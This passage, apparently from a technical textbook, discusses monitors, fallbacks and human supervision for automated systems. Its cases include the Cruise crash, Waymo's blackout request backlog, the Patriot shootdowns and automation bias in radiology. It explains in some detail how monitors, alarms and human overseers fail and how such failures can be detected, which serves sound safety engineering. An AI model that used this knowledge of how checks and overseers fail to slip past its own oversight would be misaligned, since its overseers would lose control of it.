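On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked late, hit her at 30 km/h and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

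The second movement was a fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that one part of the driving software detected collisions and chose the response. The car would either stay where it was or pull out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It should have stayed where it was after this collision.

In an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what went wrong. The car moved because of two errors, neither of which would have been enough alone. The software tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately, so it classified the frontal impact as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by stopping at the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and could still have stayed where it was, but its map mislabelled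 the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot.

A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because of a much cruder signal, one wheel turning differently from the others because her body was resisting the car. This mismatch triggered a degraded mode 5.8 seconds after the impact, which brought the car to a halt. Without that, Koopman notes, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

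Cruise had chosen a fallback that depended on the car perceiving the collision accurately, but a car's perception is likely to be wrong during a collision. The person was so close that the car's body blocked part of the lidar's view. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

The threshold rule for alarms also applies to this choice. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the probability that someone is underneath it is below about 1 in 10,000. Software that has just lost track of a pedestrian can't justify an estimate that low. Koopman recommends that the car establish where every nearby pedestrian is, including under the vehicle, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. In this case the wait would have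 been short, because the remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

Staying put can also be the wrong choice, because a stationary car on a motorway may cause a second, worse crash. Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic also put pressure on Cruise's designers. But the Cruise crash happened on a street with a 25 mph limit, where a blocked lane would have been mostly a nuisance.

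Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and said the updated software would have kept the car still. It estimated that the flaw could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal a flaw that rare, so engineers have to look for it by working out what each fallback will do if the software's assessment of the situation is wrong.

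### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A fallback that works well for one car can also fail when hundreds need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases it first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car may cross, and the car waits for the answer.

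Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the basic rule worked. The requests for confirmation caused the delays. Waymo (2026) gave the utilities commission a timeline. Lights were out from about noon without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or return them to the depot. Fortune describes videos of cars halted in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

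Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. That count overstates the backlog's effect because it includes cars stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it, and Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved.

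A fallback shared by many cars can fail quickly when demand rises. If the remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 25 arrive, hardly anyone waits. If demand rises by less than half, to 36 a minute, the backlog grows by six requests every minute. After half an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and a new request will take six minutes to reach a person. The waiting cars also slow the traffic, and some of them block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that clearing such a jam may mean freeing certain cars first, which is difficult when remote assistance handles each car in isolation.

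The average number of requests per car is therefore the wrong basis for sizing this kind of fallback. A power cut gives every car in the area the same problem at once, which makes it a common-cause failure of the fallback. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. The rule had changed little as the fleet grew.

Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert monitors the whole fleet, which no individual car could do. The drawback of the regional marking is that cars will cross more dark intersections without a person's check. The change is probably still worthwhile given the 7,000 crossings, but the value of the check depends on how often the remote staff had been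 answering "no", which Waymo hasn't said. A time limit on each request would also help. If no answer came within, say, 20 seconds, a car could pull over before the intersection instead of waiting in the lane.

### A toothbrush that stopped reporting

In a clinical trial, a fallback can harm the data as well as the patient. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) describe several trials they ran. One, Oralytics, was meant to improve the brushing habits of people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, a learning algorithm used data from an electric toothbrush to decide whether to send the person a prompt. Sometimes the data arrived late because the toothbrush was badly docked or the wireless connection had failed, and sometimes they never arrived because the toothbrush had no internal memory.

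When the algorithm couldn't retrieve the data it needed, the system chose among the available options with equal probability. These decisions weren't tailored to the patient, so some people presumably received a prompt they didn't need, and others missed one that would have helped.

Random choice suits a trial because, with known probabilities, researchers can still compare what happened after a prompt with what happened without one. If the system had sent nothing whenever data were missing, people with poor connections would have received fewer prompts, and researchers could have mistaken the effect of a bad connection for the effect of the prompts. Random choice would be unacceptable for a drug dose, where a wrong choice can injure someone.

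The designers also have to record when the fallback was used. In a deployment of HeartSteps, which encourages people to be more active, step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision, and the algorithm used estimates instead. Nobody logged the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them. Ghosh and colleagues say this made it impossible to reconstruct how the algorithm had made those decisions.

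### Warnings, restrictions and hard stops

A monitor can escalate to stronger fallbacks in stages, and Dai and colleagues propose three. When a signal passes a hard threshold, the system's permitted actions become narrower. If the breaches persist, it reverts to a conservative policy. If the risk stays high, a person must authorize each action before the system commits to it.

For the company's bill-paying agent, a similar ladder might look like this:

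1. One suspicious invoice holds up that payment and sends a warning to the accounts department.
2. A third suspicious invoice on the same day lowers the limit per payment from £1,000 to £100 until somebody has reviewed all three.
3. An attempt to pay an account that isn't on the approved list stops all payments at once.

Lowering the limit only after several flags in a day keeps false alarms from disrupting the business. Suppose the agent handles 50 honest invoices a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. A rule that lowered the limit after one flag would be triggered by false alarms on about 39% of days. A rule that required three flags would be triggered by them on only 1.4% of days, or about once in 70 working days. If a fraudster sent five false invoices a day and the monitor had a 50% chance of flagging each one, the three-flag rule would still lower the limit on at least half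 of all days.

However, a patient fraudster can stay below the limit by sending one or two invoices a day, so the company also needs a count over a longer period. Counting is unsuitable when a single breach can cause serious harm. The car's braking monitor, for example, has to act on the first obstacle. The third step also acts on the first breach, because an honest agent has no reason to pay an unlisted account.

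### Returning control without switching back and forth

A latched fallback stays in force until someone resets it, even if the signal that triggered it has returned to normal, whereas an unlatched one ends by itself. Latching makes sense when the signal can return to normal while the cause remains. After a collision, for example, the readings may look normal although a person is lying under the car. A latch would have held the Cruise car in place until a remote worker released it.

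Releasing a latch takes a person's time, so a fleet that latched every car at every dark traffic light would recreate Waymo's backlog. Latching after a collision is practical because collisions are rare and, except in a disaster such as an earthquake, seldom happen to hundreds of cars at once.

The fallback for fog should be unlatched. Suppose the monitor estimates once a second the range at which the lidar could detect a parked car, and limits driving speed to 30 km/h when the estimate is below 30 metres. If the true range is 30 metres and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 metres, half of them will fall on each side of the threshold. If the same threshold is used to impose and lift the speed limit, it would switch on or off every two seconds on average.

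The rover described earlier avoided this with a stricter threshold for returning control, an arrangement called hysteresis. If the restriction ends only when an estimate exceeds 36 metres, a chance reading will lift it about once in 12 minutes. Requiring the estimate to stay above 36 metres for 60 seconds straight, called a dwell time, practically rules this out if the errors are independent. But real fog is patchy, and at 30 km/h the car covers 500 metres in 60 seconds, so a clear stretch longer than that will end the restriction even if more fog lies ahead. The dwell time should apply only to the return, because a delay before the fallback starts would use up time the car may need.

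Switching can also occur without any noise, because the fallback changes the situation. With a 0.6-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 24.4 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 10.8 from 30. Suppose the lidar's range is 20 metres, and the monitor checks whether the car could stop within that range at its current speed. At 50 km/h it can't, so the monitor slows it to 30. The car can then stop within range, so the monitor lifts the restriction, the car speeds up, and the cycle repeats. Before lifting the restriction, the monitor has to check whether the car could stop within range at the speed it would return to.

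There should also be a limit on how many times the system can return to normal operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends resuming only after the cause is gone and the system has renewed authority to act, and it warns that repeated automatic recovery attempts can add wear, physical contact and work for people. A simple rule is to latch the fallback the third time it starts within an hour.

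### When the monitor goes silent

A dead monitor looks the same as one that has found no problems, so engineers have the monitor send a regular message, often called a heartbeat, while it is working. In the car, the monitor could report to the brake unit every tenth of a second, and the brake unit would start a fallback after three missed reports.

A frozen monitor may keep sending its last "all clear", so each message should carry a new number and the time of the lidar sweep it is based on. A fresh message doesn't prove that the monitor can still detect anything. While parked, the car can test this by adding an artificial obstacle to the monitor's input and checking that the monitor raises an alarm.

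A car can respond less drastically when its monitor goes silent than when the monitor raises an alarm, because silence isn't evidence of an obstacle. If the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it does so during 30 seconds without a monitor is less than one in a million. An emergency stop in traffic is probably riskier, so the car should slow down, pull over within those 30 seconds and stay there. But if the controller reports faults just as the monitor goes silent, one cause may have affected both, and the car should brake at once.

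The fallback must not depend on anything whose failure could also keep the monitor from reporting. In the pilot study of MiWaves, an app meant to help young adults use less cannabis, the decision algorithm and the program that delivered its messages ran on one machine and shared its memory. Ghosh and colleagues report that memory problems eventually crashed both. A fallback on the same machine could easily have crashed too. The car's emergency braking likewise has to work without the mobile network or the remote operator.

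If a system's actions can wait, its fallback should be to stop acting. If the bill-paying agent's monitor stops responding, the bank can hold payments until the monitor is back, but frequent outages will make the company pay its suppliers late.

### A template for one trigger

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to write down, for every condition they monitor, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority over the event. For the fog restriction, the entries could be:

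| Entry | The car in fog |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The lidar can detect a parked car from farther away than the 24.4 metres needed to stop from 50 km/h |
| Signal | Estimated detection range, once a second |
| Threshold | Range below 30 metres, or no new estimate for two seconds |
| Response | Slow to 30 km/h; return to 50 km/h after 60 seconds in a row above 36 metres |
| Deadline | 30 km/h within four seconds of the threshold |
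| Authority | The monitor acts alone and the controller cannot overrule it; after the third restriction in an hour, only the remote operator can lift it |

The deadline follows from the other entries. The threshold leaves 5.6 metres to spare, so if the range shrinks by up to 1.4 metres a second, the car has four seconds before it could no longer stop from its original speed. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds, which leaves about one second for the monitor to react. If the estimates stop altogether, the two-second wait leaves too little time for gentle braking, so the car has to brake at about 3 m/s².

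A car that drives straight into a fog bank can lose most of its detection range within a second, much faster than the deadline allows for. That case needs its own trigger, with a lower threshold and hard braking as the response.

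## Giving a human supervisor a part that a person can perform

Many monitored systems rely on a person. The car's remote operator lifts the fog restriction, a radiologist takes a second look at a flagged scan, and an accounts employee reviews the held invoices. These people are monitors or fallbacks, and like any others they take time to respond, miss some demands and sometimes intervene without need. Engineers expect figures for all three before they install a lidar, and psychologists have been collecting the same figures for people since the 1940s.

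### Watching for something that rarely happens

The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) tested this with a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step per second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour session. Those who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

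McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, studied why people get worse at detecting signals during a watch. They compared how 99 young adults responded to weak and strong signals at the start and end. By the end, people were more reluctant to report a signal, were worse at telling signals from noise, and more often missed even obvious signals. The equivalent faults in a machine would be a raised threshold, a noisier sensor and a sensor that sometimes switches off. A bonus for every detection might make people more willing to report signals, but it probably wouldn't fix the other two problems.

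Mackworth's observers had 24 signals an hour to keep them alert. If a car's controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, a person who watches it for 2,000 hours a year would see about one failure in five years. Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

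A person's coverage therefore falls as the primary system improves. If an AI system went from being wrong in half of its decisions to being wrong in 1%, it would make 50 times fewer errors. With a checker who performed like Wolfe's volunteers, undetected errors would fall from 3.5% of decisions to 0.3%, which is only about 12 times fewer.

### Taking back control

A driver who has to take over from an automated car needs time to look up, understand the situation and act. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had practised.

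The slowest response matters more than the average in deciding how much time to allow a supervisor, and it can be far longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when asked to do so in non-emergency conditions. The slowest of them would have exceeded the ten seconds that the UN rule gives drivers before the car begins to stop itself.

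Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel without being in control of the car. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car at 50 km/h travels about 500 metres in that time. Much of this evidence comes from simulators, where people expect something to happen and nobody can get hurt. Drivers on a familiar commute may well be slower.

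### When the supervisor follows the machine's mistake

An attentive person with plenty of time can still fail as a monitor by accepting the machine's output when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it makes a human check less independent than it looks.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

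| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A hospital that tested its most experienced radiologists while the software was working well would find that they were right 82% of the time. It might then assume that they would also correct 82% of the software's errors. If the software were wrong on 5% of scans, the hospital would expect those errors to cause wrong ratings on 0.9% of scans. Going by the experiment, the true figure would be 2.7%.

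The AI in this experiment was simulated, and its 12 errors in 40 are far more than a hospital would accept. But radiologists would have more reason to trust a product with fewer errors, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

Experience may protect people better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. When the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in only 23% of readings, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 30 readings in each condition.

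Which decision the person makes also matters. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. A hospital that checked only how they categorized the images would have missed most of the harm, because in 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

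One common safeguard is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. They can still change their minds, but there is then a record of when they do. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A supervisor's confidence after seeing the AI's answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

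### Why a better system makes the job harder

Bainbridge (1983) explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, and they leave people whatever they couldn't automate. People are usually left to check that the automation is working and to take over when it isn't. Checking requires hours of attention to a process in which almost nothing happens. It also requires a person to judge decisions that were assigned to a computer because it could make them faster or better. Taking over requires practised skill and current knowledge of the process, and operators lose both when the automation does the work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

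Alarms require less sustained attention from a supervisor, who only has to respond when one sounds, but frequent false alarms can slow that response. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly the more needless alarms they had heard in the previous two hours.

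This slower response is called alarm fatigue, although tiredness is only part of the cause. A nurse with several patients has good reason to finish one task before checking an alarm that is nearly always false. Improving the primary system makes the problem worse, because when real failures are rarer, a larger share of the alarms is false.

There is less evidence on loss of skill, but it is worrying. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

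Some skills fade faster than others. When Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, the pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the skills a supervisor needs most: keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognizing instrument failures.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else it could hit by mistake. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where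 friendly aircraft also fly. The US Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to trust it after using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way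 from the United States, so the operators had little other information.

The British investigators found that the operators had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says they had less than ten seconds, which is hardly enough time to radio the neighbouring battery, though a minute would be. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile themselves. They followed their rules for self-defence, so a requirement for human approval would not by itself have saved the Tornado.

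Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check before Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first ready launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considered unjustified. Under the new safeguard, an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

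US Patriot units fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition flights. Even a very rare misclassification could therefore lead Patriot units to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks but not to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and better sharing of information between air-defence systems. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

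These changes were slow to take effect. Recommending more operator control is easier than training operators to exercise it. Hawley reports that errors similar to those of 2003 were still common when the Army tested new software in 2006. As late as fiscal year 2016, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

### Who supervises driverless cars

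Under the standard SAE definition, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it can't manage. This job has little in common with a Patriot operator's. In remote driving, the person steers or brakes. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by the task, not the equipment, so a desk with a steering wheel doesn't prove that anyone drives from it.

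In early 2026, seven American companies described their operations in letters to Senator Edward Markey. The truck company Aurora (2026) sent one of the more detailed replies. The table combines the letters with delay figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey later obtained from some of the companies.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
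| Aurora | Advise | Not given | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 | 7¾-hour shifts, with a 10-minute break per 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Suggest or approve paths | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | 7½ hours at the desk |
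| Waymo | Advise; a special team can move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | About 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | Advise | At worst 333 ms | Not given |

None of the letters gives the number of vehicles per operator. Waymo has 70 staff for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each, but the cars aren't all on the road at once, and each request goes to whoever is free. Waymo says that staff answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before the answer arrives. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff help, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on people.

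The delays matter less for advice than for driving. Senator Edward J. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no study or federal standard that sets a limit on delays for remote assistance. His office says he is preparing legislation on delays and qualifications.

Aurora has the clearest safety requirement. A truck must stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. This protects against a missing answer but not a wrong one, and a wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. All the companies say that their software rejects unsafe advice, but a car often requests help because its software can't assess the situation, in which case it may not be able to assess the answer either. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues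 that the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That is the right test, but applying it requires the figures that the companies are withholding.

### Whether the law should require oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. This requirement was to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI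 has been published*. Those for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require, for the reasons shown by the experiments on vigilance and automation bias. Green argued that the policies also do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and shift the blame for its errors to the person who was supposed to catch them. Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using the algorithm or relying on the oversight.

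The Patriot reprimand and the criminal case against the Uber operator both fit Green's argument about blame. But the argument counts only against untested oversight, and people do work well with AI in some jobs. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report on a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, in which software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The radiologists found 338 cancers this way, compared with 262 under the usual practice of two readings for everyone, with 44% less reading and about the same rate of false alarms. The trial didn't measure how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, but it shows that a well-defined division of work can produce better results than people working alone.

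Much of the dispute comes from using "oversight" for very different jobs. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate them mathematically. They treat the AI system as a program that sometimes pauses, puts a question to a person and continues with the answer. A question counts as "real" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. Stopping the program doesn't count as an output. This gives three roles:

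- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real questions. The person can let it finish or stop it. A route planner that offers one route to accept or reject works this way.
- In endpoint action, the program asks one real question, and the answer is the final output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In involved interaction, the program asks several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver and the planner work out the destination, stops and timing together.

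Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring can't satisfy a law that demands "effective" oversight, and that lawmakers should encourage involved interaction. Each real question a person asks the program reveals something about how it reached its result. But a long exchange makes it harder to tell whose decision caused a harm. They also warn that the person's role can shrink in practice. For example, a court treated a German credit-scoring system as automated decision-making even though a person formally made the final choice.

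The classification helps expose token roles, but it leaves out what happens if the person does nothing. A Patriot operator has a trivial role in the decision to fire in both modes, because the operator can only allow or prevent the launch. Yet an inattentive operator lets an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode and may let Patriot shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode. The preference for more interaction is also debatable, because an emergency stop is trivial in the mathematical sense but may be the most valuable control a person has. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that it is crucial for safety.

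Sterz and colleagues (2024) give four conditions for effective oversight. The person must understand the system, be able to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. A regulator could check these conditions by asking what the person has to notice, how long they have, what they can change, and what share of planted errors they catch.

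### Designing the job

The best questions for a person are ones they can answer using information the machine doesn't have. The car's remote operator can say whether a police officer is waving traffic through. An accountant can say whether the supplier delivered the goods. "Do you approve this payment?" is a worse question, because the easiest way to answer it is to trust the agent. The person also needs to be free to say no. Waymo measures its remote staff on handling time as well as correctness. If a company puts too much weight on speed, its staff may approve doubtful requests because refusing takes longer to explain.

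The number of systems one person can handle depends on whether they watch or answer. Someone who watches ten cars in turn for two seconds each leaves every car unobserved for 18 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 250 metres. A person who only answers requests can handle far more. If each car asks for help every 30 minutes on average and an answer takes 20 seconds, one person could in theory serve 90 cars. But that person would never be idle, and requests would pile up whenever several came close together. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average wait before the person starts on a request is roughly

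$$W = T \cdot \frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $T$ is the average time per answer and $\rho$ is the share of time the person is busy. With 45 cars, the person is busy half the time and a car waits 20 seconds on average. With 81 cars, the wait is three minutes.

Sharing requests among staff shortens waits considerably. If ten people together serve 810 cars, each is still busy 90% of the time, but the average wait falls to about 13 seconds. But whoever answers doesn't know what the car was doing a minute earlier. Sharing also doesn't help when one event makes every car send a request at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when the staff can't keep up.

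To keep people attentive, designers can shorten the watch or make the signals more frequent. Mackworth's results suggest changing the person every half hour if the job is to watch. Aurora's staff respond to requests instead of watching for hazards, so their 12-hour shifts are less worrying, but still long for someone who has to make good decisions at the end. Airport scanners make signals more frequent by inserting pictures of fake weapons into images of real bags, which also shows managers how many threats the screeners miss. The accounts department could plant false invoices in the same way, as long as the bank can't pay them.

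Supervisors need to practise without the machine to keep their skills. A hospital could have its radiologists read one session in five unaided. Those sessions would be slower or less accurate, but the old procedure would remain usable as a fallback. Remote operators can practise on recordings of difficult requests, including some where the car's own proposal is wrong, so that they don't mainly practise agreeing with it.

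Some decisions, such as the car's emergency braking, leave no time for a person to act. A person has time only if the slowest response the designer can reasonably expect, plus the time the fallback needs, fits within the time budget. When it doesn't fit, a person can still make part of the decision in advance. The Patriot crews could not examine every track in seconds, but their commanders could have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have, and set aside corridors where returning aircraft were safe from automatic fire.

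## Testing the monitor and keeping it valid in use

After choosing a monitor, a fallback and a job for the supervisor, a designer can still only predict how well they will work. Testing usually starts with the monitor alone and adds the other parts one at a time. If engineers tested a whole self-driving car first and it hit an obstacle, they might not be able to tell whether the lidar, the trigger, the brakes or the remote operator caused the crash.

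### From the monitor alone to the whole chain

In the first tests, engineers present the monitor with known hazards and check that it raises an alarm in time. For the car at 50 km/h, the hazards are obstacles of various heights, distances and materials, in dry weather and in rain. The most informative cases are close to a limit, such as an obstacle 0.75 metres high at 21 metres, which the lidar should barely be able to detect. The tests also need harmless scenes, such as steam from a grating, to measure false alarms.

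Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Vardal and colleagues point out that two kinds of image damage at five strengths each give 25 versions of a data set, and five kinds would give 3,125. They also suggest testing a learned monitor on data from another source, because the monitor may do well only on images that resemble its training data.

The next step is fault injection, in which engineers make the primary system fail on purpose. They can freeze the controller's output, delay it by half a second, delete every pedestrian from its list of objects or shift each object one metre to the left. They should write down beforehand which trigger each fault should set off and how soon, because otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever the monitor does. Injected faults show whether the monitor can respond to a kind of failure, but not how often the controller will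 fail in that way.

Engineers then break the monitor itself:

- **Silence.** They stop its program while the car is moving. The brake unit should notice after three missed reports, or 0.3 seconds.
- **Stale data.** They feed it the same lidar sweep over and over. The brake unit should reject the monitor's messages because the sweep's time is out of date.
- **A wrong clock.** They set its clock wrong by a tenth of a second and check whether anything detects the error.

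Testers should repeat some of these tests with a fault in the controller at the same time, because a shared power supply or clock could make the monitor and controller fail together.

The last tests cover the whole chain, from the obstacle to the end of the fallback. The Cruise car in San Francisco would have passed a test that ended when the car first stopped, because it stopped less than two seconds after hitting the pedestrian. For the car at 50 km/h, the test should therefore continue until the remote operator has answered and the car has either driven off safely or stayed where it was.

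The operator should be a regular member of staff on a normal shift who doesn't know which requests are tests, since people who expect a problem respond faster. Testing this way is practical. An operator who serves 45 cars, each asking for help every 30 minutes, receives 90 requests an hour. If one in 100 is a planted case in which the car's proposal is wrong, the company collects 300 results in about 330 hours, or some 42 shifts.

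### Why 300 clean tests are needed

Suppose a monitor misses a share $p$ of all demands, and that each demand is independent of the others. The probability that it handles $n$ demands without a miss is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

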